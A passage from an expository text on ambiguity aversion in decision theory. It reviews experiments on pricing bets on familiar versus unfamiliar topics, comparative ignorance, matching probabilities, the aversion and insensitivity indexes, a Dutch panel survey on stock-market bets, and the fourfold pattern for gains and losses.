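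### Twelve pairs of propositions

The fifth experiment did this without asking for probabilities. Heath and Tversky asked 68 students for the cash value of bets that paid $15 if a proposition was true. One proposition was that the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles, and its complement was that the distance is less. They paired this familiar topic with an unfamiliar one, whether Beijing and Bangkok are more or less than 3,000 miles apart. Another pair used the share of undergraduates living in campus housing at Stanford, the students' own university, and at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

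There were 12 such pairs of topics, with four bets in each, and every student priced one bet from each pair. About 17 students therefore priced any given bet, and nobody priced both a proposition and its complement. These were the average prices:

| Source | Average price of a bet | Implied total for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | $7.12 | $14.24 |
| Unfamiliar topics | $5.96 | $11.92 |
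| Coin toss | $7.00 | $14.00 |

A person who prices bets at their expected value would average $7.50 over the two sides of any topic, whatever they believe about it. The students paid nearly 20 percent more to bet on familiar topics than on unfamiliar ones, and their average price was higher for the familiar topic in 11 of the 12 pairs. They paid about as much for bets on familiar topics as for the coin toss, but their total for unfamiliar topics was about 15 percent below the coin's. The students therefore priced bets lower when the topic was unfamiliar, not whenever the chances were unknown.

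The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because of how the students were paid. The experimenters would pick one pair of bets, and a few randomly chosen students would play whichever of the two they had priced higher. This gave students a reason to rank their bets correctly but not to state accurate prices, since a student who halved every price would play the same bets.

Medians point the same way. Heath and Tversky counted a violation of additivity when the median price was higher for the familiar proposition than for the unfamiliar one, and at least as high for its complement. Five of the 12 pairs met this condition and none met the opposite one. Campus housing gave one of the clearest results:

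| Proposition | Median price if true | Median price of the complement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 85% of Stanford undergraduates live on campus | $7.50 | $10.00 | $17.50 |
| More than 70% of undergraduates in Las Vegas live on campus | $3.00 | $7.00 | $10.00 |

The Stanford total exceeds the $15 prize by $2.50, so anyone who paid both prices would be sure to lose that amount. But these medians come from different students, and perhaps no single student was willing to pay both.

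### Comparing prices across people

Medians ignore much of the data, so Heath and Tversky also compared every price for a familiar proposition with every price for the matching unfamiliar one. Let s be the share of these comparisons in which the familiar proposition H has the higher price than the unfamiliar proposition L, leaving out ties. Let s′ be the same share for not-H and not-L. They hold that under expected utility

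s + s′ = 1,

because additivity requires that for every comparison favouring H over L there is another favouring not-L over not-H. A preference for familiar topics should push the total above one. It was above one in 10 of the 12 pairs, below one in one pair and exactly one in the other.

For one person, the equality is the rule that people with additive probabilities switch. Someone who prices H above L must price not-H below not-L, so exactly one of the two comparisons favours the familiar topic.

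The experiment compares one person's price for H with another person's price for L, but the argument still works if everyone turns probabilities into prices in the same way. Let person i give H a probability of h, and let person j give L a probability of l. If h > l, person i's price for H is higher than person j's price for L. Then 1 − h < 1 − l, so person i's price for not-H is lower than person j's price for not-L. If h < l, both comparisons reverse. Each pair of people again contributes exactly one comparison in favour of the familiar topic.

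People do not all price bets alike, however, and additivity by itself does not deliver the equality. Take two people with additive probabilities and a prize of $100. Person 1 prices a bet at $100 × P and gives H a probability of 0.90 and L a probability of 0.95. Person 2 is far more cautious, prices a bet at $10 × P, and gives H a probability of 0.10 and L a probability of 0.05. Their prices are:

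| | H | L | not-H | not-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $90.00 | $95.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Person 2 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $9.00 | $9.50 |

H has the higher price in two of the four comparisons with L ($90 and $1, each against $0.50). Not-H has the higher price in three of the four comparisons with not-L ($10 against both $5 and $9.50, and $9 against $5). These shares, 0.50 and 0.75, sum to 1.25, so an experimenter would report a preference for the familiar topic, even though each person's four prices are consistent with additivity.

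Here tastes and beliefs are correlated, because the person who pays more also thinks both propositions are likely. The same total can arise without this correlation. Suppose one person prices bets at $100 × P and another at $40 × P, and both give H a probability of 0.5 and L a probability of 0.9. Only one of the four comparisons favours H, but all four favour not-H, so the total is again 1.25. It is enough that people differ in how much they will pay and that opinion on the familiar topic is more evenly balanced.

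If each person's prices are proportional to probability, that person's prices for a proposition and its complement add up to the same amount on every topic, and so do the average prices. In the first example, the average prices total $55 for H and not-H, and $55 for L and not-L. In the second example, both totals are $70. A mix of such people could not have produced the gap between $7.12 and $5.96.

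Averages have a different weakness, since a cautious person's total depends on how evenly a topic divides. With the square-root utility above, an even topic gives a total of $7.50 and a lopsided one $12.30. This could explain the lower average for unfamiliar topics only if opinion on them were more evenly balanced than on familiar ones. But the second example raised the shares above one by making the familiar topic more balanced. A difference in balance therefore has trouble explaining both results, while a real preference for familiar topics explains them easily.

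The direction of the result is more reliable than its significance test. A split of 10 to 1 or better has a probability of about 0.006 if each pair of topics is a separate coin toss, but the same 68 students supplied the prices for all the pairs, so the pairs may not be independent. If each student had priced all four bets in a pair, the experimenters could have compared prices within each student, which would have removed the effect of some students being more generous than others. But pricing a familiar and an unfamiliar topic side by side may itself lead a student to price them differently.

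### Does the comparison create the effect?

Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, argue that people avoid an ambiguous bet when they compare it with a less ambiguous one, or compare themselves with someone who knows more. Under this comparative ignorance hypothesis, someone who sees only the ambiguous bet estimates the chance of winning and pays little attention to how vague the estimate is.

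They tested this with Ellsberg's two urns, in the form of bags of poker chips. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, give the results for 141 Stanford students, who stated the most they would pay for a ticket with a $100 prize:

| | Known bag | Unknown bag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same students priced both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 | $9.49 |
| Separate groups priced one bag each | $17.94 | $18.42 | −$0.48 |

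Because students chose which colour to guess, the $9.49 gap is strong evidence that the complementary sum is lower for the unknown bag. That evidence disappears when separate groups set the prices. Sums could still be slightly below one, since people with a favourite colour might pay extra for it.

When the two bags were presented together, the price of the known bag rose by $6.40 and the price of the unknown bag fell by $3.57, so the known bag accounted for about two thirds of the change in the price gap. Einhorn and Hogarth had warned that such a gap may come from the known urn. If comparison mainly makes the known bag more attractive, paired tests make people seem less willing to pay for an ambiguous bet on its own than they are.

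In the first experiment, each person priced a bet on only one colour. Dolan and Jones (2002), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, describe another that included bets on both an event and its complement. A bag held 10 white balls and 20 that were red or blue in an unknown mix. Some people priced four bets with a $50 prize, on white, on "red or blue", on red, and on "blue or white". Others priced only the two bets with known chances or only the two ambiguous ones. The gap between prices for known-chance and ambiguous bets was again smaller when separate groups priced them, particularly for the bets with the better chance of winning.

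Fox and Tversky also ran the test with natural events instead of an urn. *Ellsberg meets Keynes at an urn* reports that people in the San Francisco area priced a pair of bets on the temperature there, one on a warm day and one on a cool day, and a similar pair on the temperature in Istanbul. Local knowledge cannot make both a warm day and a cool day more likely, so a higher price for both local bets shows a preference for the local source.

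Chow and Sarin (2001) repeated the comparison between joint and separate pricing. They too found a larger gap between prices for known and unknown chances when the same people priced both kinds of bet. But separate groups still paid more for known chances, and they concluded that the effect's complete disappearance under separate pricing is a fragile result.

### Separate groups that still disagreed

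Dolan and Jones found no sign that comparison matters. They asked 93 students at the University of Newcastle to price bets that paid £10 if a blue ball came out of a bag of 100 blue and green balls. Students learned the exact number of blue balls in a known bag, but only a range centred on the same number for an ambiguous bag, such as 40 to 80 instead of 60. One group priced both kinds of bag side by side, a second priced only known bags, and a third priced only ambiguous ones.

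The payment method gave students a reason to state their true prices. Each bet had a sealed envelope containing a random amount between 10p and £10. The student received that amount if it was at least as high as their stated price, and otherwise played the bet. A student who understated their price risked receiving less than the bet was worth to them, and one who overstated it risked having to play the bet when they would have preferred the money.

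Dolan and Jones added each student's price for a likely win to the price for the matching unlikely one, for instance 60 blue balls and 40. These are the median totals:

| Chances of winning | Priced together: known | Priced together: ambiguous | Gap | Separate groups: known | Separate groups: ambiguous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | £10.00 | £10.00 | £0.00 | £9.90 | £9.25 | £0.65 |
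| 90% and 10% | £10.00 | £9.00 | £1.00 | £9.50 | £8.00 | £1.50 |
| 80% and 20% | £10.00 | £9.30 | £0.70 | £8.45 | £6.90 | £1.55 |
| 60% and 40% | £10.00 | £8.30 | £1.70 | £8.50 | £6.00 | £2.50 |

The working paper gives the last gap as £1.50, which does not match its medians. Comparative ignorance predicts larger gaps when people price the bets together, but in every row the gap is larger when separate groups price them. A test for an interaction found no significant difference between the two sets of gaps.

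That test had about 30 students per group, and the middle half of the separate group's totals for the ambiguous 60/40 bets ran from £3 to £9, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, such as a true difference of £1 between the gaps. The results count against the claim that the gap vanishes without comparison, but much less against the weaker effect that Chow and Sarin found.

The order of the questions strongly affected prices. Among students who priced both kinds of bag, those who began with the smallest chances of winning had median prices of £6 and £4 for the ambiguous 60/40 bets, a total of £10. Those who began with the largest chances had medians of £4 and £2.25, a total of £6.25. The total for the known bags was also lower in the second group, at £8 compared with £11. A total below the prize is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison with known bags.

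The paired bets were also not true complements. Every bet won on blue, so a bet on the bag with 40 to 80 blue balls was paired with a bet on a second bag with 20 to 60 blue balls, instead of a bet on green from the first bag. A student who suspected that the experimenters had skimped on blue balls might expect 50 in the first bag and 30 in the second. Those chances sum to 0.80 without violating additivity, because they belong to different bags. Such suspicion may explain some of the shortfall in the ambiguous totals.

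The same doubt applies to the experiment that Arlo-Costa and Helzner ran with 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first question, separate groups stated what they would pay for a ticket that won $55 if a black chip was drawn from a bag. Average prices were $15.33 and $13.65 in the groups shown the known bag, and $5.42 and $6.40 in those shown the unknown bag. These gaps are large for people who had not yet seen the other bag. But the students could not choose their colour, so they may have thought that black chips were scarce, and nobody priced a bet on white. Everyone in a discussion class also received the same questionnaire, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

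### What people know and what they price

Dolan and Jones suggest a way to reconcile their results with the earlier ones. In the three-colour experiment, everyone knew that the same bag could be used for bets with known chances and bets with unknown chances, even if they priced only one kind. Chow and Sarin also told everyone about both kinds in the experiments where they found a weaker effect in separate groups. The Newcastle students in separate groups did not know about the other bets. Neither did the people in a further experiment by Chow and Sarin, where considerable ambiguity aversion remained. On this explanation, comparative ignorance would depend on which bets people price, and would show up only if they know that other bets exist.

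This fits the three-colour results but makes little psychological sense. If contrast with a clearer bet puts people off, it should affect those who know about the clearer bet more than those who don't. It also doesn't fit the results for the bags of poker chips, where the gap disappeared even though the groups that priced one bag apparently saw only that bag.

Who chose the winning colour explains more. Where the gap vanished, people picked their own. In Newcastle and at Carnegie Mellon, the experimenters fixed it, so suspicion that the unknown bag was stacked against that colour could lower its price with or without a comparison. The three-colour experiment also fixed the colours, but people there priced both a bet on red and a bet on its true complement, so suspicion about red would lower one price and raise the other.

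The Newcastle students who priced only ambiguous bags may also have made comparisons. They saw eight of these bags, some with a range of 10 balls and others with a range of 40, and a diagram of each bag showed the unknown part as a white area. Fox and Tversky allowed that a person who sees only the unknown urn may think of a 50–50 urn unprompted. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gap between separate groups can be attributed to comparisons people make in their heads.

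A cleaner test would ask one group to price bets on both colours in the same unknown bag, and another group to do the same for a known bag. Each person's two prices would then add up to a total for true complements, and nobody would see the other group's bag.

Later work mostly supports some role for comparison. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* found support for the hypothesis in a market setting. The experiment in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, where a preference for known chances disappeared once nobody knew what the urn held, is consistent with the other half, about people who know more.

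Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, narrow the idea of competence further. They argue that people dislike betting on their ignorance only to the extent that they see the answer as knowable. They cite a 2002 experiment by Chow and Sarin in which people bet on which of two apples had more seeds. Bettors paid more while the apples were whole than after someone had cut them open and counted the seeds, although the bettors knew equally little in both cases.

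Their experiments add a third bet to Ellsberg's two, on which colour is in the majority in the unknown urn. Someone who bets on the colour of a ball drawn from that urn may win even after picking the minority colour, whereas the majority bet depends only on the urn's contents. People who were averse to ambiguity tended to prefer betting on the draw. Someone who prefers the draw for both colours must give the two majority bets a lower complementary sum than the two bets on a draw, even though all four concern the same urn.

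## Matching probabilities and population surveys

The price a person puts on a bet depends on how they value money as well as on how they treat the event. Experimenters can avoid this by finding the bet's matching probability, which is the known chance of the same prize that the person finds as attractive as the bet. One way to find it is a choice list. Each row of the lists in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity* (Henkel, 2022) offered a choice between €10 if a particular weather event occurred and €10 with a known chance. The known chance rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 points.

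People should bet on the event when the known chance is zero and take the known chance when it is 100 percent, so they switch somewhere in between. If a person bets on the event against a 40 percent chance but not against a 45 percent chance, the matching probability lies between the two, and the researcher records the midpoint, 42.5 percent.

Each row is one half of a paired test, and a second list for the complement supplies the other halves. If the person switches between 45 and 50 percent in the second list, the measured complementary sum is 0.425 + 0.475 = 0.90, and the true sum lies between 0.85 and 0.95. A single paired test shows only whether the person chooses the risky option on both sides at one known chance, so it can miss a sum below 1 if the person favours one side.

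Long lists of choices are tiring, so von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, showed members of the public one choice at a time, between betting on an event and betting on a known chance. The known chance started at 50 percent, then went up if the person bet on the event and down if they did not. Three or four choices narrowed the matching probability to a range between 1 and 10 percentage points wide.

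With this method, a person could pretend to prefer the event in order to be offered higher known probabilities in later questions. The researchers removed this incentive by having the computer choose, before the first answer, which question would determine the payment. If a person's answers never led to that question, they answered it at the end.

### Why utility and distorted chances drop out

Let m be the matching probability of E. As in the paired test, utility cancels because both bets have the same two outcomes, which leaves

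w(m) = W(E).

Someone who is neutral towards ambiguity weights an event exactly as they would weight a known chance equal to their belief, so W(E) = w(P(E)). Then

w(m) = w(P(E)), so m = P(E).

The distortion of known chances cancels because the same w appears on both sides. A neutral person's matching probabilities therefore sum to one, however cautious they are about money or known chances. This holds even for the person with square-root utility who priced two complementary $15 bets at only $7.50 in total. As before, this assumes that the prize is worth the same from either source.

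### Events with unknown beliefs

An experimenter can reasonably assume that most people think the colours in a two-colour urn are equally likely to be drawn, but there is no similar basis for assuming what they believe about stock prices. Suppose a person's matching probability is 0.35 for the event that the AEX, the main Dutch share index, rises by more than 10 percent in six months. They may think the chance is 35 percent, or they may think it is higher but dislike betting on it.

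The complement helps to separate these explanations. If the person is neutral, their matching probability for "no such rise" is 0.65. If it is 0.55 instead, the two matching probabilities sum to 0.90, and no belief about the AEX can explain why the sum falls 0.10 short of 1. For a person whose matching probabilities follow a straight line, such as the earlier 0.6P + 0.15, the sum is the same for every P, because any increase in P raises one matching probability by as much as it lowers the other.

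If matching probability is a curved function of belief, the sum for an event and its complement depends somewhat on what the person believes. Einhorn and Hogarth's formula, for instance, gave a sum of 0.83 for an event with an even chance and 0.89 for an unlikely one, with the same attitude to ambiguity. A sum other than one still rules out neutrality to ambiguity.

### Three events and two indexes

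Researchers cannot detect insensitivity from one event and its complement alone. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced two indexes, one for aversion and one for insensitivity, that can be calculated without knowing the person's beliefs. The researcher divides the possible outcomes into three non-overlapping events and measures a matching probability for each event and each union of two events, six in all.

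Let s be the average matching probability of the single events and c the average for the unions. The indexes are

aversion = 1 − s − c;

insensitivity = 1 − 3(c − s).

Each union of two events is the complement of the third, so the aversion index is the average amount by which the matching probabilities of an event and its complement sum to less than one. The insensitivity index depends on how much more a person values a union than a single event. For an ambiguity-neutral person, the average matching probability is one third for single events (s) and two thirds for unions (c), so both indexes are zero. Someone who values unions no more than single events has an insensitivity index of one.

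If s is 0.35 and c is 0.55, aversion is 1 − 0.35 − 0.55 = 0.10 and insensitivity is 1 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.40. These are the averages for the person with 0.6P + 0.15, whatever they believe about the three events:

| Beliefs in the three events | Matching probabilities of the events | Matching probabilities of their complements | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.45 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.45 | 0.35 and 0.55 |
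| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.27 | 0.35 and 0.55 |

The beliefs drop out of the averages because they always sum to one over the three events and to two over the three unions.

The three-event design is a belief hedge, which is the term Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021, *Belief hedges*) use for a set of events chosen so that the unknown beliefs offset each other. An event and its complement form a simpler belief hedge. The resulting indexes are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity and do not require people to maximise expected utility when chances are known.

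In the general version, which Henkel sets out, the aversion index is one minus twice the average of all the matching probabilities. The insensitivity index is

1 − Cov(m, v)/Var(v),

where v is the size of an event, meaning the share of the basic pieces that it contains. Single events here have size 1/3 and unions 2/3. The fraction is the slope of a straight line fitted through matching probabilities plotted against size. In the worked example, matching probabilities rise by 0.20 on average when size rises by 1/3. The slope is 0.6, and insensitivity is again 0.40.

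The method requires people's preferences to be complete and consistent, and a better prize or a better chance must never make a bet less attractive. No event in the design should be close to impossible or certain. *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2022), an earlier version of the Dutch survey paper, explains that the indexes are independent of the researcher's choice of events only if the line is straight between its two ends. If it is curved, two researchers who divide the same stock returns at different points can get different index values for the same person.

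### Time pressure and distant weather

Baillon and colleagues first applied the indexes to decisions under time pressure. Time pressure made people more insensitive, but not more averse to ambiguity. The students in this task were ambiguity seeking on average, as von Gaudecker and colleagues note, so their complementary sums were typically above one. A paired test on an event with an even chance could easily have missed the effect of time pressure, because greater insensitivity does not change the choice at that point.

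The result has at least two possible explanations. People in a hurry may fail to work out how likely an event is, or they may form a vaguer idea of its likelihood. The second explanation fits models with multiple priors, where insensitivity is the width of the range of probabilities a person considers. Henkel tested it by asking people for that range directly.

The 126 participants, almost all of them students, bet on how the average temperature would change from one day to the next. For example, an event might be a fall of more than 1.8 degrees Celsius. The days were either four days or eight weeks away, and forecasts are vaguer for the later date. Participants gave their best guess of each event's probability, then used a slider to widen it into a range. They also filled in choice lists for the three events and their unions. Henkel repeated everything with the temperature scale divided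 at different points. These are the average results, with complementary sums computed from the aversion index:

| Time until the event | Division of the scale | Width of the stated range | Insensitivity | Complementary sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | First | 0.27 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| Four days | Second | 0.27 | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Eight weeks | First | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Eight weeks | Second | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.11 |

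When the event moved further away, the stated range widened by 0.18 and insensitivity rose by 0.16 to 0.20. Insensitivity rose most among people whose ranges widened most, and did not rise among those whose ranges hardly changed. Across people, the correlation between the two measures was 0.40 to 0.54, or 0.51 to 0.63 after correcting for measurement error. This is good evidence that vagueness about probabilities contributes to insensitivity.

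It does not seem to be the only cause. In the simplest model with multiple priors, insensitivity should equal the width of the range, but in all four rows it is about 0.2 larger. Participants may have understated their ranges, since their earnings did not depend on the ranges they gave. Or some insensitivity may come from difficulty with the task, which would also fit the effect of haste.

The complementary sums are also a problem for that model. They average more than one, so these participants mostly liked betting on the weather. If the weight on the worst case were fixed, a wider range should have pushed the sums further from one, to about 1.19 for the first division and 1.17 for the second, but they barely moved. Henkel also found no relationship between aversion and the stated range. More ambiguity therefore made people less sensitive to likelihood without producing a shortfall.

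### Surveys of the general population

Students who volunteer for experiments may not be typical. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) measured matching probabilities for Ellsberg urns in a large representative sample. Von Gaudecker and colleagues report that the results indicated ambiguity aversion on average and an average insensitivity of about 0.4. But a substantial number of people had negative insensitivity, meaning they reacted too strongly to changes in likelihood.

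Ambiguity aversion also appears outside the rich countries where most experiments take place. L’Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017) studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found it in every country for bets in which participants could win money but not lose it. They also found insensitivity. However, the student samples provide little evidence about the rest of each country's population.

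The Dutch survey by von Gaudecker and colleagues is unusual because it measured the same people repeatedly. It ran six times between November 2018 and May 2021, in a panel recruited at random from the population register. The researchers invited the person in each household who makes the financial decisions, and 2,177 people gave usable answers at least twice. A winning bet paid €20. Most of the bets depended on what a €1,000 investment in the AEX would be worth after six months:

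| Value of the investment | Average matching probability | Average for the complement | Complementary sum | Actual frequency, 1999–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Less than €950 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

All three sums are below one. The averages give an aversion index of 0.07 and an insensitivity index of 0.78. The table shows this insensitivity. "More than €1,100" and "less than €950" each have a matching probability of 0.36, which adds up to 0.72, but a bet that wins in either case has a matching probability of only 0.42.

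If everyone's matching probabilities followed a straight line, the three sums would be equal. They range from 0.88 to 0.98, so the line is only an approximation, and how far each sum falls below 1 depends partly on the event in the survey question.

Individual results vary far more than the averages. The researchers estimated each person's attitude separately for each wave, then again on the assumption that it stayed the same in all waves. Their estimates imply these complementary sums:

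| | 5th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wave separately | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| All waves together | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.26 |

Combining the waves narrows the distribution, as expected if part of the variation in a single wave is error. But a quarter of the people still have combined estimates of 1.06 or higher, so sums above one are common even though the population's average is below one.

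### Contradictory answers

A matching probability exists only if a person switches once. Someone who prefers betting on the event to a 30 percent chance of winning, but prefers a 35 percent chance to the event, and then prefers the event to a 40 percent chance, has no single switching point. Henkel prevented this by having the computer fill in the whole list after one click. The step-by-step method in the Dutch survey also prevented it, because each answer ruled out part of the scale.

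Both solutions always produce a number, but they hide mistakes that a longer list would expose. In the step-by-step method, later answers also cannot fully correct a mistake in the first choice. If a person with a matching probability of 0.45 mistakenly bets on the event in the first choice, all later choices will offer known chances above 50 percent, so the recorded value cannot be below 0.50.

Another mistake is to give an event a lower matching probability than one of its parts, which violates a rule called set monotonicity. The Dutch survey allowed eight tests of this rule per wave. People broke it in 14 percent of the tests, and in each wave 55 percent of people broke it at least once. Mistakes were more common when people thought the two events had occurred about equally often in the past. For example, "at most €1,100" contains both "less than €950" and "€950 to €1,100". People gave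 it a lower matching probability than "less than €950" 10 percent of the time, and a lower one than "€950 to €1,100", which they thought much more common, 24 percent of the time.

Such errors affect the two indexes differently. Someone who answers at random has matching probabilities that average one half for both single events and unions, so their expected aversion is zero and their expected insensitivity is one. If 20 percent of a group answer at random and everyone else has an insensitivity of 0.25, the group's insensitivity will average 0.40, and a researcher could mistake carelessness for moderate insensitivity shared by everyone. Always choosing the middle of the list gives the same expected values as answering at random, while always taking the known chance gives the largest possible aversion.

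von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore modelled errors explicitly. They treated each measured matching probability as a point on a straight line plus a random error, and required that the line neither slope downwards nor react more strongly than the person's beliefs. Median insensitivity was then 0.60, compared with 0.82 for the index. The index had exceeded one, which no consistent person can do, for a quarter of the sample. The distribution of aversion changed little, so the evidence for a shortfall is less sensitive to how researchers treat errors than the evidence for insensitivity. The model also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation better than the indexes did.

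Random errors do not explain everything, though. The average matching probability was 0.56 for "€950 to €1,100" but only 0.52 for "at most €1,100", which includes it, and errors that average zero cannot reverse the order of two averages. The survey asked about the three unions after the three single events, and perhaps people favoured the known chance more as the questions went on. That would lower the matching probabilities of the unions and raise both indexes. Asking half the participants about the unions first would show how much of the shortfall comes from the order.

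### The same people over time

People's estimates in the first three waves correlated only weakly with those in the last three (0.25 for aversion, 0.36 for insensitivity and 0.32 for the size of a person's errors). Von Gaudecker and colleagues applied the correction by Gillen and colleagues, using one early wave to remove the error from another. The corrected slopes were 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, none significantly different from one. Attitudes seem to have been highly stable but noisily measured.

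If attitudes did not change, a correlation of 0.25 would imply that a quarter of the variation in a single wave's estimates of aversion reflects lasting differences between people. Averaging six waves would raise that share to about two thirds. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about a population's average from one survey, but they will often be wrong if they classify individuals from a single session.

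However, if a person misreads the questions the same way every six months, or habitually prefers the picture of the wheel of fortune that represents the known chance, the correction counts this as part of their attitude.

Average attitudes changed a little. Complementary sums rose by about 0.05 between the first and last waves. In May 2020, soon after the pandemic caused sharp swings in share prices, ambiguity aversion, insensitivity and errors were all temporarily above trend.

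In November 2019 the survey also asked about the coming winter, for example whether it would be at least one degree Celsius warmer than the average of the previous five winters. After a similar correction, a person's aversion to betting on the AEX predicted their aversion to betting on the winter almost one for one, with a slope of 1.04. The slope for insensitivity was only 0.60. This fits the idea that aversion is largely a personal trait, while insensitivity depends more on what a person knows about the topic. But both sets of questions had the same format, so lasting habits in answering such questions could also help explain these slopes.

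### Opposite types behind one average

An average sum of 0.93 doesn't show whether everyone has a small shortfall. To find out, von Gaudecker and colleagues used a clustering method to sort people into four types by their aversion, insensitivity and errors. The table converts their estimates into complementary sums. The last two columns show how often each type would give each double answer in a paired test, assuming that errors in the two choices are independent. The test compares a known chance of one half with an event that the person thinks has an even chance.

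| Type | Share of people | Complementary sum | Insensitivity | Risky on both sides | Ambiguous on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 25% | 25% |
| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 72% | 2% |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | 1.11 | 0.64 | 13% | 41% |
| High noise | 20% | 0.92 | 0.47 | 30% | 20% |

The averse type accounts for the whole shortfall, because the other three types together average about 1.01. In a paired test, about 36 percent of this population would choose the risky option on both sides and 22 percent would choose the ambiguous option on both sides. This 14-point excess is about the same as in some of Binmore and colleagues' results, even though more than a quarter of the people have a large shortfall.

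The choice of four types is partly a matter of convenience. With three types, the ambiguity-seeking people are absorbed into the other groups, and with eight, most of the new types lie between the original four. People vary continuously, so the share in each type depends on where the boundaries are drawn. The noisy type's choices also reveal little about attitudes to ambiguity. Its members broke set monotonicity in 25 percent of comparisons, about twice as often as the others. They were 65 years old on average and had the lowest scores on a test of numerical skill, whereas the near-neutral type had the highest scores and the most education.

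The types help predict who owns shares, funds, bonds and other risky assets. Ambiguity-averse people were 23 percentage points less likely to own any than near-neutral people, and ambiguity-seeking people were 10 points less likely. After adjusting for age, gender, education, income, wealth, numerical skill and aversion to known risks, the gaps were 8 and 2 points. The remaining difference between the averse and seeking types is statistically significant. Since these two types are about equally insensitive, the difference probably has more to do with their complementary sums than with insensitivity.

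Owning shares might also influence attitudes, because shareholders learn how markets behave and may become more willing to bet on them. But a person's aversion to ambiguity was much the same for winter temperatures as for the stock market, so inexperience with shares is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

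## Unlikely events, losses and experience

In the Dutch survey, the average complementary sum was 0.88 for one stock-market event and 0.98 for another. The same people answered both sets of questions, so the sum seems to depend on something about the event. Experimenters have varied how likely the event is, whether it brings a gain or a loss, and how much people can learn about it. Many of them asked only about an event and not about its complement, so their results don't determine the sum.

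### Liking ambiguity on one side only

Suppose an event has a chance of about 10 percent and a person's matching probability for it is 0.15. The person then prefers the ambiguous bet on the event to a known 10 percent chance. This preference is consistent with subadditivity if the same person's matching probability for the complement is 0.75. The two matching probabilities sum to only 0.90 because the one for the unlikely event is about 5 points above its chance, while the one for the complement is about 15 points below.

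A paired test at 10 and 90 percent would miss this shortfall, because the person chooses the ambiguous bet at 10 percent and the risky one at 90 percent, as an additive person might. An experimenter who asks only about the unlikely event, and finds a subjective probability of 0.15, can't tell whether the complement's is below 0.85, as it must be for the sum to fall short of one.

### Losses reverse the reading

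Let a bet lose $20 if E occurs and nothing otherwise, and set the utility of nothing at zero. The ambiguous bet is worth W(E)u(−$20), and a risky bet that loses with a known chance p is worth w(p)u(−$20). Because u(−$20) is negative, the better bet is the one with the smaller weight on the loss. A person who prefers the risky bet must have

W(E) > w(p),

which is the opposite of what the same preference implies for gains. If they also prefer the risky bet when the complement brings the loss, then W(not-E) > w(1 − p), and

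m(E) + m(not-E) > 1.

Here m is the known chance of losing $20 that the person finds just as bad as the ambiguous bet. Choosing the risky bet over the ambiguous one for both an event and its complement implies that the two values of m sum to more than one for losses and less than one for gains.

One attitude can produce both. A bet that loses $20 on red is a bet on black with both payoffs moved down by $20. Take someone with a matching probability of 0.4 for each colour when they can win. If moving the payoffs changes nothing in how they weigh the colours, they will swap the ambiguous bet for a known 0.4 chance of escaping the loss, which is a 0.6 chance of suffering it. The same goes for the other colour, so the loss sum is 1.2. In general, on this view,

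loss sum = 2 − gain sum.

Schmeidler's theory and the worst-case prior model both have this property. Prospect theory weights losses separately, so it allows any combination of the two sums.

### The fourfold pattern

In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) used bets on stock indices and found what they call a fourfold pattern. People avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

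The pattern is simpler in terms of weights. Seeking ambiguity for an unlikely gain means overweighting an unlikely event, and so does avoiding it for an unlikely loss. The two attitudes to likely events both mean underweighting. All four are therefore signs of insensitivity, and insensitivity does not determine the complementary sum. Each of these people shows the whole pattern, if the same numbers apply to gains and losses:

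| | Matching probability of a 10% event | Matching probability of a 90% event | Complementary sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Person 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Person 3 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

The second person may be the closest to the stock-index data. *Learning under ambiguity* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2012 version of the stock-index experiments as evidence from choices that the subjective probabilities of complementary events sum to nearly one, together with subadditivity in the mathematicians' sense. Baillon and Bleichrodt concluded that prospect theory fitted their data best, noticeably better than Schmeidler's theory and the model that weights the best and worst cases.

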